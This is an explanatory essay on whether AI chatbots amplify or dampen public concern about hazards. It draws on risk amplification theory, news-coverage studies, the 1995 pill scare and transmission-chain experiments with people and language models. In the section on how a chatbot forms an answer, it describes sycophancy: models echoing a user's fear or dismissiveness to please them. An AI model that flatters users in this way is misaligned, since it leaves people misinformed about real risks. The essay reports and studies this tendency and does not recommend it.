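# How AI chatbots raise or lower public concern about risks

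## Risk signals, amplification and what a chatbot adds

AI chatbots are conversational systems that run on large language models, programs that learn from a very large body of text to predict how a passage continues. The AI summaries that search engines place above their results also come from such models. People now ask chatbots about outbreaks, vaccines, chemicals and failing banks, and ChatGPT alone had 700 million weekly users by mid-2025, according to *Technological folie à deux* (2025). Researchers in risk communication have spent decades studying how newspapers, broadcasters and neighbours pass on news of a danger. They now have to work out whether chatbots leave the public more or less worried than the evidence warrants.

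In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a man sees the headline "Chemical in bottled water doubles kidney cancer risk" above a picture of the brand in his fridge. He asks a chatbot whether he should worry. The chatbot searches the web, finds the study behind the headline and answers that over twenty years about 4 in 1,000 people who drank the contaminated water developed kidney cancer, compared with 2 in 1,000 of those who did not, so his risk remains small. He feels better, but whether he should depends on what the answer left out and what one compares it with.

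### The social amplification of risk

The usual starting point for such cases is *The Social Amplification of Risk*, in which Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) asked why some hazards that technical experts rate as minor set off strong public reactions, while others that experts rate as serious draw little interest. Their theory begins with a risk event, such as an accident, a leak or the discovery of pollution. News of the event travels as risk signals, which are any messages from which people infer how serious the hazard is. The signals pass through "stations", including the scientist who assesses the risk, the agency that manages it, the news media, activist groups, opinion leaders, and friends and colleagues. Each station takes in only some of what reaches it, interprets that part and sends out a new message, so it can change a signal both when receiving it and when retelling it. Amplification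 is an increase in the message's alarm or attention along the way, and attenuation is a decrease.

This selection can start very early. In 1984 the US Environmental Protection Agency assessed ethylene dibromide, a fumigant for soil and grain, when the public was intensely concerned about contaminated food and groundwater. The agency knew that leaded petrol was also a significant source of exposure, but it concentrated on food and water. Journalists, politicians and the public therefore heard about the cancer risks from food and water but not from the air.

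Kasperson and colleagues identified four properties of information that can amplify a risk: its volume, how much experts dispute it, how dramatic it is, and the symbols it evokes, such as a mushroom cloud for nuclear power. They thought a large volume of information could amplify a risk whether or not it was accurate, because repeated stories fix attention on one hazard and revive memories of earlier failures. They also doubted that reassuring claims could cancel frightening ones, even in balanced coverage, and cited the physicist Alvin Weinberg's remark that it is much harder to "unscare" people than to scare them. If that holds for chatbots, a calm answer will have difficulty undoing the fear caused by an alarming headline.

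People's responses to the signals have further effects, which the paper that introduced the framework compares to ripples from a stone dropped in a pond. It describes the radioactivity from the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant as unlikely to kill anyone. Yet the accident devastated the plant's owner and brought stricter regulation and more opposition to reactors everywhere. Operators around the world also began shutting reactors down and restarting them more often for safety checks. Shutdown and restart are the riskiest phases of running a plant, so the response may have added to the physical danger. In a smaller case, Switzerland recalled and burned 200 tons of Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese because of bacterial contamination. Rival French producers were pleased at first, but worldwide consumption of the cheese, including theirs, then dropped by more than 25%.

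Such effects can last after public worry fades. *Why Do Countries Regulate Environmental Health Risks Differently?* describes a case from the researchers Frewer, Miles and Marsh in which press attention to genetically modified food made people see more risk and less benefit in it. Worry about the risks faded as coverage declined, but people still rated the benefits lower at least a year after the first reports.

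Attenuation, in which the public underreacts to a risk, is studied less than amplification and may do as much harm. Kasperson and colleagues listed indoor radon, smoking and driving without a seat belt as well-documented dangers that drew little public interest. A chatbot that calmed every worried user would ease needless worry about the bottled water, but it would also reduce justified worry about radon.

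### Louder than what?

The idea that stations distort a risk signal implies that an undistorted signal exists, and critics have questioned this since the year the framework appeared. Rayner (1988), in *Muddling Through Metaphors to Maturity*, objected to the picture of a risk signal that exists outside society until society amplifies it. In many disputes experts are scarce or disagree, so nobody can identify the correct level of concern. The sociologist Arie Rip worried that this picture leads officials to correct the public when the experts may be the ones who are mistaken. The James Hutton Institute's *It was like the Titanic*, a blog post by a risk researcher, illustrates the problem with everyday examples. Counting how often people write "Zika" on Twitter does not show how many mentions are too many. The researcher's partner, a statistician, knows the odds of a plane crash better than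 the researcher does but is the more nervous flyer, and it is not obvious which of them has the risk wrong.

The framework's developers wrote that there is no such thing as "true" and "distorted" risk, yet in the same article they called public reactions puzzling because experts had assessed the risks as minor. This inconsistency matters when researchers try to use the framework to judge public responses. *The social amplification of risk framework* (Kasperson, Webler and colleagues, 2022) reports on a study of the American opioid crisis in which the framework helped the researchers organise the history, including the muted public response before 2011, but gave them no way to assess whether society had responded appropriately.

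Busby and Duckett (2012), in *Social risk amplification as an attribution*, concede most of this in their reply. They treat amplification as something people accuse one another of, with phrases such as "crying wolf", rather than as a measurable property of a response. Interviews and focus groups about bird flu and similar outbreaks in Britain support this view. Busby and Onggo (2012), in *Managing the social amplification of risk*, describe participants who thought the press was sensationalising bird flu, and others, especially virologists, who thought it was underplaying the disease out of scientific ignorance. The researchers had expected lay people to use expert statements to correct their own first impressions, but found no evidence that they did. People explained away the views that differed from theirs.

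But Busby and Onggo still considered the subject worth studying, because beliefs about risk change what people buy and whom they trust, whether or not the beliefs are correct. A wide gap between two groups therefore matters even when nobody knows which group is right. In their simulation of two parties who each suspect the other of exaggerating or minimising, the suspicion drove their views much further apart, and in its more complex forms it left anxiety raised indefinitely after the outbreak had ended.

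The objection defeats any unqualified claim that a chatbot "distorts the risk", but it is much weaker against a claim that compares the chatbot's answer with a specific text. For example, we can check whether an answer is more alarming than the article it summarises by comparing the two, without knowing the true risk.

### Three reference points

A chatbot's answer can be compared with the source text it draws on, the best expert estimate of the risk, or what the person would otherwise have read. The same answer can do well on one comparison and badly on another. Suppose the study in the bottled-water case included a warning that the people who drank the most water also smoked more, which could account for some of the extra cancers. Suppose also that a food safety agency had pooled all the available studies and put the risk at 2.2 in 1,000 for drinkers and 2 in 1,000 for everyone else.

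| Reference point | What it contains | The chatbot's answer by comparison |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Source text (the study) | 4 in 1,000 against 2 in 1,000, with a warning about smoking | Somewhat more alarming: same figures, no warning |
| Best expert estimate (the agency's review) | 2.2 in 1,000 against 2 in 1,000 | Much more alarming: ten times the extra risk |
| What he would otherwise have read (the news article) | "Doubles", with no starting figure | Less alarming |

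The chatbot's short, one-paragraph answer contained no false figures, but it attenuated the signal relative to the press and amplified it relative to the experts. "Chatbots calm people down" and "chatbots exaggerate" could therefore both accurately describe that answer.

Each comparison has a weakness. The source text is the easiest to use, since a researcher can lay the two texts side by side, but a faithful summary of a misleading article scores perfectly and misleads just as much as the article. The expert estimate comes closest to what most people mean when they ask whether concern is warranted, but Rayner's objection also applies most strongly to it. The estimate for smoking is solid, while an estimate in the first week of an outbreak may be a wide range that changes every few days. The third comparison matters most for deciding whether the spread of chatbots makes things better or worse,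 and it requires guessing what people would have done instead. The man with the bottled water might have read a second article, phoned his sister or done nothing.

An alarming text also does not necessarily alarm its readers. A report for Britain's Health and Safety Executive, HSE (2001), rejected the idea that lay people passively absorb what experts and the media tell them; they combine it with experience and other knowledge. People can also worry more about a risk without changing what they do. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Media amplification, model source cues, and expectancy violation in public acceptance*, showed 491 people material about an AI system for health questions that stressed either its benefits or its dangers. In this study, AI was the hazard itself, not a source of information about another hazard. The people who read about dangers saw more risk in the system, but on average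 they were no less willing to use it. Scoring the wording of chatbot answers therefore cannot, without further evidence, show how frightened readers became or what they did afterwards.

### Dread, framing and proportion

Probability explains only part of how much a hazard worries people. Dread, the feeling that a hazard is uncontrollable and catastrophic, raises perceived risk regardless of the odds. Nieman Reports' *Understanding Factors of Risk Perception* gives the example of being eaten by a shark, and rates cancer high in dread too. Hazards that are invisible or hard to understand, such as industrial chemicals, also frighten people more. Kasperson and colleagues argued that a train wreck that kills many people may cause little wider disturbance, because everyone understands trains. A small accident at a reactor or genetics laboratory can cause much more, because people take it as a sign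 that nobody is in control and worse may follow. *The social amplification of risk and low-level radiation* (Kasperson, 2012) describes distrust as an important contributor to amplification.

Framing is choosing and wording facts so that one interpretation stands out, even when every fact is true. "Doubles the risk" and "two more people in a thousand" describe the same result. The headline gave the relative risk, which is the ratio by which the chance of harm changes, and the chatbot gave the absolute risk, which is the chance itself. A chatbot can also frame by order (putting the reassurance first or last), by comparison (with smoking or with a dental X-ray), or by repetition (using the word "cancer" once or six times).

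Calibrated risk communication aims to leave people about as concerned, and about as certain, as the evidence supports. Someone alarmed by a headline about bottled water should probably end up less worried, while someone whose house is full of radon should end up more worried than before. A person can also be right to worry about a new virus and right to be unsure how bad it is. An answer that presents the danger as settled fact would make that person too certain, even if it left them appropriately worried.

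Concern can be well calibrated without strictly following the death rate. People also care whether they chose a risk, whether they can do anything about it, and whether it could kill many at once. Kasperson and colleagues counted some of these as legitimate concerns that technical estimates leave out. Two people with the same figures can therefore reasonably differ in how much they worry, and a chatbot can be wrong only about the figures and how certain they are.

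### How a chatbot forms an answer

A developer first trains the model on a huge collection of web pages, books and articles. By learning which words tend to follow which, the model also learns a lot about the world and how people write about it, including what they emphasize. News media give rare and dramatic hazards disproportionate coverage, so a model that learned from news text may associate "reactor" with catastrophe more readily than it does "radon". The collection also contains a lot of cautious official prose, which counteracts this tendency.

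In the next stage, training on human ratings, people compare alternative answers to the same question, and the developer adjusts the model towards the kind they prefer. Other models now do some of the rating, following written rules. If raters like a soothing tone, the model becomes more soothing in general. If they reward caution, it may add "see a doctor immediately" to answers about complaints that do not need one. Raters also tend to like being agreed with, which is one source of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the view or mood its user has shown. A sycophantic model gives frightened users more frightening answers and dismissive users more dismissive ones, so an average over all users might show no change.

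Many chatbots then use retrieval, which means they fetch current web pages and base the answer on them. This is the stage most like a newspaper's choice of stories. A search for "is this chemical dangerous" returns pages about danger, and whether the top result is from a tabloid or a food agency may affect the answer more than anything the model learned in training. For a hazard that emerged last week, retrieval is almost the only source of information, because the training text ends before the event. A chatbot that doesn't search may describe last year's situation and so play down a real outbreak.

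Finally, the model writes its answer one word or word fragment at a time, condensing several pages into a few paragraphs. It can drop hedges at this step, which are words or phrases such as "may" or "early data suggest" that mark a claim as uncertain. The bottled-water answer lost its warning about smokers here. Word choice is partly random, so the same question can get a firmer answer one time and a softer one the next. Many current models also draft their reasoning and run several searches before they reply, which gives them more chances to catch an omission but also more text to condense.

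### Where a chatbot differs from a newspaper

In their 2022 update, Kasperson and colleagues add social media to the list of stations but not chatbots, and it is not obvious where chatbots would fit. The original framework has two main channels, the news media and informal networks of friends and colleagues. People use their informal networks partly to check what they heard in the news. The man with the bottled water used a chatbot for that check. The chatbot took the place of a knowledgeable friend, but it drew on much the same material as the press.

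Newspaper editors decide what their readers hear about, whereas a chatbot mostly answers the questions a person asks. This removes some of the effect of repeated coverage, since people don't get a stream of chatbot answers they didn't request. It also means that hazards people don't ask about, such as radon in the cellar, go unmentioned. Even if every answer is accurate, a person's overall picture of danger can remain as lopsided as the news that prompted the questions.

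Readers can also ask a chatbot follow-up questions, such as what the absolute figures are or what the study's critics think, which they can't do with a newspaper article. Germany's radiation protection office has published research on how to design a chatbot that gives people information on demand in radiological emergencies (BfS, 2026). But an anxious reader can also keep asking the same question in different words. The reader then creates the volume of information that Kasperson and colleagues attributed to the press.

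A chatbot adapts to the user over a long conversation. The 2026 version of *Technological folie à deux*, a paper about chatbots and mental health, describes a "single-person echo chamber" in which the chatbot repeats users' own interpretations back to them in amplified form, so that they seem independently confirmed. The paper calls many aspects of its proposal speculative and does not establish how common the pattern is, even among vulnerable people. For ordinary questions about outbreaks or chemicals, it is so far little more than a reason to test long conversations as well as single answers. Adaptation can also help, as when a chatbot tells a pregnant woman that a warning applies to her and tells her brother that it does not apply to him.

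Lastly, a few models serve very many people. If a widely used model often omits a certain kind of caveat, the omission recurs in millions of private conversations that no editor or rival sees. A newspaper's error is easier to notice because other papers may get the risk right and readers can see the disagreement. Several chatbots trained on similar text may even seem to confirm one another, and Kasperson and colleagues noted that people more readily believe a statement they hear repeatedly, especially from different sources. But having so few models also makes a fault easier to fix, because a developer who finds it can change the model once and alter the next answer for everyone.

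## How news coverage and word of mouth change a risk message

A chatbot that adds some alarm to a story could still be better than a newspaper or a worried relative that adds more. Researchers have studied newspapers mostly by counting articles, whereas they have studied word of mouth by asking volunteers to retell a text to one another.

### What people die of and what they read about

Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025) compares what Americans died of in 2023 with what the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Fox News website wrote about. The analysis covers 15 causes, which account for 76% of American deaths. Heart disease and cancer made up 56% of these deaths and 7% of the coverage, while homicide and terrorism took up more than half of the coverage. In the New York Times, homicide's share of the coverage was 43 times its share of the deaths, and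 terrorism's was over 18,000 times. The balance of coverage was nearly the same in all three outlets, despite their different politics. Acisu (2025), in the methodology document of the same title, found a similar pattern across more than 200 national news sources.

The terrorism ratio is less reliable than the others. Terrorism killed 16 people in the United States in 2023, and dividing by such a small number gives a very large ratio almost regardless of how much newspapers cover terrorism. Acisu's count also includes articles about terrorism in foreign conflicts, and Hamas attacked Israel that year, so the ratio compares worldwide coverage with American deaths. The heart disease figure doesn't have this problem.

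Coverage doesn't follow changes in the danger either. Isch, in *Death in the news*, tracked 14 causes of death in major American newspapers from 1999 to 2020 and found that changes in the number of deaths explained only about 2% of the changes in coverage. The Annenberg School for Communication's *How News Coverage Distorts America's Leading Causes of Death* reports that Isch's collection contained 823,406 articles, with one article about heart disease for every 323 deaths from it. Isch also scored the articles' tone and found that those on dramatic risks such as homicide were more negative and threatening, while those on chronic illness were fairly neutral, so the tone of the news exaggerates the same hazards as the amount of coverage does.

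Our World in Data does not want newspapers to cover causes of death in proportion to how many people they kill. Nearly 2,000 Americans die of heart disease every day, and a paper that reported this each morning would soon lose its readers. But disproportionate coverage does harm if people treat the number of stories as a measure of the number of deaths, or as evidence of a trend. In 23 of 27 Gallup surveys since 1993, most Americans said there was more crime than the year before, although crime fell a lot over the period.

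It is harder to show that the coverage causes such beliefs. Our World in Data cites a 2024 survey in which 33% of Americans who often get local crime news were extremely concerned about crime affecting them or their family, compared with 10% of those who rarely get it. But worried people may seek out crime news, and people in dangerous areas have reason both to worry and to read about it. The Technical University of Munich's *Risk perception influenced less by media than previously thought* describes a study whose participants, contrary to the usual assumption, did not overestimate how often people die in dramatic ways. Deaths among people they knew shaped their sense of risk more than the media did. Unbalanced news coverage is therefore weak evidence that readers have a distorted view of danger.

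The risks people search for online differ from those the news emphasizes. The World Economic Forum's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2019) covers an earlier analysis of deaths, Google searches, and coverage in the New York Times and The Guardian. Cancer caused just under a third of the deaths in that analysis and received 13 to 14% of the coverage but 37% of the searches. Heart disease caused about a third of the deaths but received only 2 to 3% of both coverage and searches. Since chatbots mostly answer people's questions, searches are probably a better guide than headlines to the hazards they will discuss.

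### Negative words and clicks

Our World in Data partly blames readers, who would rather click on a story about a murder than one about kidney disease. Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023), in *Negativity drives online news consumption*, tested a narrower version of this idea, that negative wording in a headline draws more clicks to the same story. They used records from Upworthy, a website known for clickbait. Between 2013 and 2015, Upworthy showed different visitors different headlines for the same story and counted the clicks on each. After filtering, the researchers had 12,448 of these experiments, with 53,699 headlines seen over 205 million times in total.

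In relative terms, each additional negative word in a headline of average length (about 15 words) raised the click rate by 2.3%, and each positive word lowered it by 1.0%. Visitors clicked on an average headline 1.39% of the time, so one more negative word would add about 3 clicks for every 10,000 times the headline appeared. No reader would notice such a small difference, but it gives editors who regularly test headlines a reason to choose the more negative one.

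Robertson and colleagues predicted that fearful and angry words in headlines would attract readers, but fearful words lowered clicks and the result for angry words was inconclusive. Sad words raised clicks. The most common negative words in the headlines were "wrong", "bad" and "awful", which have little to do with hazards. The study is good evidence that negative wording attracts readers, but it does not support the idea that frightening wording does. It also measured clicks rather than feelings, so it cannot show whether readers became more worried.

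Matias (2024), who helped publish the archive, reported that 22% of its tests may not have assigned headlines to visitors at random, probably because a server stored one version of a page and showed it to everyone for a while. Robertson and colleagues repeated their analysis without the suspect tests and got nearly identical results.

A chatbot is under less pressure to attract readers than a news outlet, because its user has already asked a question. But if it bases its answer on news pages, it starts from text that editors may have written to win clicks.

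### The 1995 pill scare

On 19 October 1995, Britain's Committee on Safety of Medicines warned that third-generation contraceptive pills doubled the risk of thrombosis, a blood clot in a vein, compared with the previous generation. *Making sense of health statistics* (Gigerenzer, 2009) reports that about 1 in 7,000 women on the older pills had a thrombosis, compared with about 2 in 7,000 on the newer ones. The public heard only the relative increase of 100%, not the absolute increase of 1 in 7,000, or about 0.014 percentage points.

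The warning also did not compare the risk of a clot on the pill with the risk during pregnancy. According to *Health*, an article in The Independent, the risk during pregnancy is twice the risk on a third-generation pill, which would make it about 4 in 7,000. A woman who gave up the pill for fear of clots and then became pregnant had therefore raised her risk of a clot. The same article reports that Furedi, who studied the scare, believed officials could have presented the research as good news, because it showed that the pill was safer than people had thought.

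Gigerenzer cites an estimate of 13,000 additional abortions in England and Wales in the year after the October 1995 warning, while The Independent reported a study that put the excess at 30,000 conceptions and 10,000 abortions. Del Bono, Francesconi and Best (2011), in *Health Information and Health Outcomes*, tried to separate the effect of the warning from seasonal changes and longer trends by comparing the change in conceptions after October 1995 with the change after October 1994. They found that the warning raised conceptions by about 7%, abortions by about 9% and births by 6 to 7%, with the largest effects among women under 25. The same comparison for 1996 and 1997, when there was no warning, showed no jump. About three quarters of the extra pregnancies ended in a birth, so the abortion figures that writers usually quote leave out most of them.

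It is less clear how many women stopped taking the pill. *The impact of the October 1995 'pill scare' on oral contraceptive use* (1997), a study of prescriptions at 100 general practices, found that the number of women on the pill barely changed. The same proportion as in the previous year no longer had a prescription after six months, and most of the change was women switching to an older type. But The Independent wrote that 41% had stopped at once, citing a report from the British Pregnancy Advisory Service, an abortion provider. Of the women who stopped, an abortion provider mostly sees those who became pregnant, so that figure can't represent pill users in general. Prescription records miss short gaps, such as when a woman threw away her packet in October and started a different pill in December. The two accounts are consistent if many of the pregnancies began in such gaps, or after women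 switched pills incorrectly.

The "double" figure came from the committee, which announced it to the media at an emergency meeting, although people often tell this story as one about irresponsible newspapers. The papers may not have amplified the committee's message at all. A chatbot that accurately summarised the warning would also have said "double". Gigerenzer believes that absolute figures would have prevented the panic. They probably would have prevented at least some of it, but we can't tell from this episode because no group of women received the warning in that form. Many surgeries had not heard of the warning before it was on the news, so a woman who phoned her doctor that day might have reached someone who knew no more than she did.

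### The same pill in France

In France, a warning about the same pills had the opposite problem of attracting too little attention. The professional drug bulletin Prescrire reported the increased risk of clots as early as 1996. The French medicines agency began publishing information about it in November 2011, and in 2012 a government committee judged the therapeutic benefit of third-generation pills "insufficient". By Prescrire's account, the public took notice only in December 2012, when Le Monde reported on a young woman who had suffered a stroke while taking one of the pills and was suing the manufacturer.

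Prescrire has an interest in showing that it was right early, and it doesn't count the articles that appeared before 2012. The sources also don't fully agree on the science, since Del Bono and colleagues write that later research disproved the doubling, while the French authorities treated the added risk as real. Even if the added risk was real, it was small for any one woman, so French women need not have been frightened from 1996 onwards. But if they had known about it, they could have asked for an older pill with little inconvenience. This kind of attenuation is also harder to see than a panic, because it leaves no spike in the abortion statistics.

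The two countries also show why news coverage is a poor single standard for chatbots. If chatbots had existed, one that found and used Prescrire's warnings might have told a French woman more about her pill in 2005 than the newspapers did. A British woman who asked in October 1995 would have needed the chatbot to supply a number missing from the announcement.

### Retelling in the laboratory

Word of mouth leaves fewer records than newspapers do, so researchers recreate it with transmission chains. The first person reads a text and retells it to a second, who retells that version to a third, and so on. Researchers can then see what each person dropped, kept or added. They have since run similar chains with language models in place of people.

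*The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains* (Moussaid, Brighton and Gaissmaier, 2015) studied how information about triclosan, a widely used and controversial antibacterial agent, passed along chains of ten people. The first person in each chain read media articles about its benefits and harms, then talked about it with the second, who talked to the third, and so on. The messages quickly became shorter and less accurate, and different chains ended up passing on quite different accounts. Judgements of how dangerous triclosan was survived the retelling much better than the facts did, because people shaped what they said to fit what they already thought, and this influenced the next person.

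When the researchers simulated this mechanism on a computer, small initial leanings grew more extreme, even if the message that started the chain contradicted them. The leaning does not have to be towards alarm. In a group that begins by thinking a chemical is harmless, the same process should make people calmer with each retelling, so the experiment is as much about how people exaggerate their prior opinions as how they exaggerate danger.

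Jagiello and Hills (2018) tested whether people favour bad news when they pass on information about a risk. They gave the first person in each chain balanced information about either nuclear power, which people tend to dread, or food additives, which they dread less. Each person wrote a message for the next, and the researchers counted the positive and negative statements at every step. Messages became more negative as they moved along the chain, especially those about nuclear power. People who received more negative information saw more risk and wrote more negative messages themselves, although those who knew more about the subject were less affected.

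In some of the chains, a person near the end received the original balanced text alongside the previous person's message, but this did not reduce the bias. Chatbots often face a similar situation, when someone has heard a frightening version of a story from a friend and asks for the facts. The result suggests that a chatbot may need to do more than present both sides. Unlike a fixed text, it could address the particular claim that frightened the person, though the experiment did not test a source that could respond to the reader.

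Acerbi (2022), in *From Storytelling to Facebook*, asked whether the content that survives retelling is also the content people share when they only have to press a button. In the first part, 1,080 people in Britain formed chains of three. Each chain began with either a neutral short story or a version in which a single different detail made it threatening, disgusting or generally negative. Coders then checked which of about ten pieces of information were still present at each step. All the stories lost information, but the threatening and negative versions lost less than their neutral counterparts, while the disgusting version did not.

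In the second part, 1,200 other people read the same stories and said whether they would share them, either anonymously on a large network or with friends. The odds of sharing were nearly twice as high for the negative story as for its neutral version. Acerbi found no reliable difference for the threatening story. The odds were about 26% higher in the anonymous condition and 18% higher among friends, but chance could easily have produced gaps of that size. The experiment may therefore have missed a modest preference for sharing threats.

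Threat also had an advantage in retelling only when the coders scored the whole story, not when Acerbi scored just the detail that differed between the two versions. The threat may have helped people remember the rest of the story without being especially likely to survive retelling itself. Acerbi used only one story for each type of content, so the particular plot could also have affected the result. The study did not measure whether the stories became more alarming, and people can remember a story well without making it more alarming.

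A chatbot that summarises an article resembles the people in both halves of this experiment. Like a person retelling a story, it writes a new text and can shift the emphasis. But it usually has the source available, as someone sharing a link does, so it doesn't rely on memory. If people retell more of the threats because they forget other details, a chatbot should show less of the effect. If they prefer to write about threats, a model trained on their writing could reproduce that preference.

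### Using these results as a baseline

Newspaper studies measure articles per death and clicks per headline, while studies of messages passed along a chain of people measure negative statements per message and the proportion of a story that survives retelling. None of these measures can be converted into an amount of worry, so they give no common scale for comparing the older channels with a chatbot.

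The chain experiments also required participants to pass something on, whereas in ordinary life most alarming stories probably stop with the person who reads them. Even in Acerbi's sharing experiment, where sharing took no effort, people said they would pass on a story in only 27% of cases anonymously and 18% with friends. A realistic account of word of mouth would have to include the stories people don't pass on, because this weakens a risk signal more than any retelling does. It would also have to allow for people who hear about a hazard from several others and notice that the accounts disagree, which can't happen in a chain where each person hears from only one other.

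To compare news, word of mouth and chatbots directly, researchers could choose one real hazard and randomly assign people to read a news article about it, hear about it from a friend who had read the article, ask a chatbot about it, or receive no information. They would then compare how worried people in each group were and how likely they thought harm was.

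## Experiments on how language models summarise threatening news

Researchers can run a transmission chain with a language model by giving each summary back to it with the same request. Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023), in *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, did this with ChatGPT-3, using the version OpenAI offered on 9 January 2023. They reused stories from five earlier experiments with people and ran five three-step chains for each story. They asked the model to shorten the story and, if necessary, omit some information, then counted how much of each kind of information survived.

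In the experiment on threats, ChatGPT-3 summarised reports on consumer products for a friend who wanted to buy one. The report on a new running shoe warned that the strap could cause sprained ankles, and also said that the fabric might smell without proper cleaning and that the maker analyses the way you run. ChatGPT-3 kept the threats and dropped most of the rest. Threat statements survived about 52 percentage points more often than the other statements (coefficient 0.523). Negative statements that weren't threats, such as the one about the smell, survived only 7 points more often than neutral ones.

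In another experiment, language models summarised a story about a girl who has good and bad luck while flying to Australia. The summaries kept more of the bad luck than the good (a coefficient of 0.117). They also mostly chose the negative interpretation of ambiguous details, such as a man taking an old woman's bag, which could be help or theft. Turning the man into a thief adds a danger that the original didn't contain, whereas dropping a neutral statement only changes the balance of a text.

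ChatGPT-3 was given the full text at each step, so forgetting the other details can't explain why it kept the threats. Acerbi and Stubbersfield think it learned the preference from its training text, which people had filled with the kind of material they like to repeat. Most of the change came in the first summary, so a single request is enough to produce it, and that is how people normally use a chatbot.

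These results do not show that ChatGPT-3 is more alarmist than a person, because the researchers tested only whether its preferences ran in the same direction as people's, not whether they were stronger. A friend who wants running shoes has good reason to care more about ankles than about smells. But if a report contains one danger among many harmless facts and the summary contains little except the danger, the shoe looks worse than it did in the report. The summary then amplifies the danger relative to the source text, even if every statement in it is true.

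### A hundred retellings

The researchers warned that later models might behave differently. In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) used Gemini 3.0 Flash, a Google model about three years newer, and much longer chains of 100 steps each. Most starting texts went through 100 separate chains. At every step the model had to share the important parts of the text with the next AI agent. After the last step, it rewrote the result for a human reader.

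One text was an invented 195-word news article about a city that plans to renovate three libraries. About nine of the 26 details the researchers tracked (34%) survived per chain, and the text shrank to about 50 words. Most of the loss happened in the first 20 retellings. The city's name survived in every chain, and the result of the council's vote survived in 30% of them. Half of the hedges were gone after one retelling.

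Ghafouri and Ferrara take the loss of hedges as a sign of growing certainty, in which a claim is repeated without the words that qualified it. The evidence for this is thin, because the article had only two hedges (a budget "likely to increase" and a mayor who "acknowledged concerns") and the three arguments that the researchers tracked disappeared just as fast. Dropping a claim along with its hedge shortens the text without making it more certain.

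Another set of texts tested certainty directly, with ten short passages that gave the same facts about artificial sweeteners and weight in wording that ranged from "speculative" to "mathematical fact". Their scores for expressed certainty, on a scale from 0 to 10, started between 2.4 and 7.2 and had all drifted to about 4.4 after 100 steps. The cautious passages became more certain, by up to 1.8 points, and the overconfident ones became less certain, by up to 2.6. Both changes are wrong for risk communication, because an early report on a new virus should sound less certain than a report on smoking, and after enough retellings by this model the two might sound much the same.

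The texts about emotion were social media posts in which someone leaves a job after five years and moves to a new city. They did not involve a hazard, which limits what they can show about hazards. Among posts that differed only in emotional intensity, the more intense ones lost the most emotion. The most intense post, with capital letters and crying, fell from 6.75 to 3.65 on a 7-point scale, and the next most intense fell from 5.05 to 1.50, while a moderately emotional one fell by less than a point.

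Other versions of the post each expressed a single emotion, and a language model classified the dominant emotion as the chain went on. After 100 steps, the original emotion still dominated in 96% of chains for anxiety, 94% for anger, 89% for joy, 32% for hope and only 4% for disgust. Most of the chains that began with disgust had shifted to hope (61%) or anxiety (33%).

The 96% figure seems consistent with the sprained ankles, since worry gets through in both cases. But it dropped to 27% when the model rewrote the text for a human reader, and that single rewrite turned over half of the anxious posts hopeful. Chatbots write most of their answers for human readers, so the lower figure probably describes them better. Ghafouri and Ferrara suspect that the model equates being helpful to people with being positive, but they didn't test this. The subject may also matter, since a notice about a chemical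 leak may lack the obvious hopeful reading that a nervous post about a new job has.

One of the texts did involve danger. It gave four arguments about whether a university should host a controversial speaker, including the risk of violence. The summaries kept 29% of that argument's key ideas, about as much as when the model was given it alone. They kept only 15% of the key ideas in the argument about the university's reputation, compared with 38% when the model was given it alone. The free speech argument was preserved about as well as the safety argument, so the model may favour persuasive arguments in general rather than frightening ones. People who read the final version gave safety more weight than people who read the original (4.43 against 4.00 on a 5-point scale), but they were no more or less willing to let the speaker come.

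About 200 people took part in each reading test. Readers of the original library article answered 81% of the factual questions correctly, compared with 42% for readers of the retold version. When the topic was sweeteners, people found the retold versions more credible than the originals. One retelling had lost some of the original's caution, and it scored 4.42 for credibility on a 7-point scale, against 3.78 for the original. People were also more willing to share the retold versions, but no more willing to use sweeteners. None of the tests measured how worried people were about a hazard.

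Hardly any news passes through 100 models before someone reads it, but some of the changes occur in fewer steps. Disgust had fallen to 16% after ten steps, and the decisive change in anxiety occurred in the first step.

Weaker models can also add danger to a story by mistake. Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, had two small open models translate BBC articles and other texts from English into another language and back 100 times. In one story, a lorry driver was fined after a load of slabs fell off on a bend and wrecked a passing car. After 50 rounds through Thai, the story had become one about a large rock hitting a bus and causing an explosion. The same chain of translations turned the fine into compensation, so the errors look random rather than biased towards disaster, although the researchers didn't measure tone. With one model, news articles lost accuracy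 more than four times as fast through Thai as through French. Stricter instructions and less random word choice reduced the loss of accuracy.

### Tone and framing in a single summary

In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) had four models summarise 1,000 interviews from the American broadcasters NPR and CNN. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, labelled each interview and each summary as positive, neutral or negative. The summary's label differed from the interview's in 22 to 26% of cases, depending on which model wrote the summary.

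That figure doesn't measure whether the summaries were gloomier than the interviews. The researchers also published how often each kind of change occurred, and adding up the relevant kinds gives the following shares of all summaries.

| Model | Became negative | Stopped being negative |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 8.7% | 11.3% |
| Llama-3-8B | 8.0% | 9.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 7.8% | 10.0% |
| Phi-3-mini | 7.4% | 13.8% |

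With every model, summarising moved more interviews out of the negative category than into it, but the imbalance is small. If GPT-3.5's 200 changes were equally likely to go in either direction, a split at least as uneven as 113 to 87 would occur about 8% of the time. Only Phi-3-mini's split is clearly too uneven to be chance. Even that may not show a calming tendency, because the result also depends on the interviews' original labels. If far more interviews were negative than neutral, a model that changed labels at random would also move more of them out of the negative category than into it.

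The labels are rough. The researchers also tested product reviews, and in one a customer likes a tablet's apps but finds its storage far too small and is sending it back. GPT-4o-mini labelled the review neutral but GPT-3.5's summary negative, though the summary has the same complaints and the same ending. A human reader could easily call both negative. The safest reading of these numbers is therefore that older models often changed the tone of what they summarised, in both directions, with little net effect on alarm.

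Alessa and colleagues also tried 18 ways of reducing these and other faults, but tone improved very little. They told Llama-3-8B to act as an unbiased summariser that omits nothing and does not alter the text's sentiment. This cut label changes in news interviews from 21.9% to 21.0%, but raised them in product reviews from 14.5% to 15.2%. The method that worked best on reviews made negative words less likely as the model wrote, which lowered label changes to 13.6%. However, it also raised the share of summaries that relied heavily on the opening of the text, from 7.0% to 18.4%.

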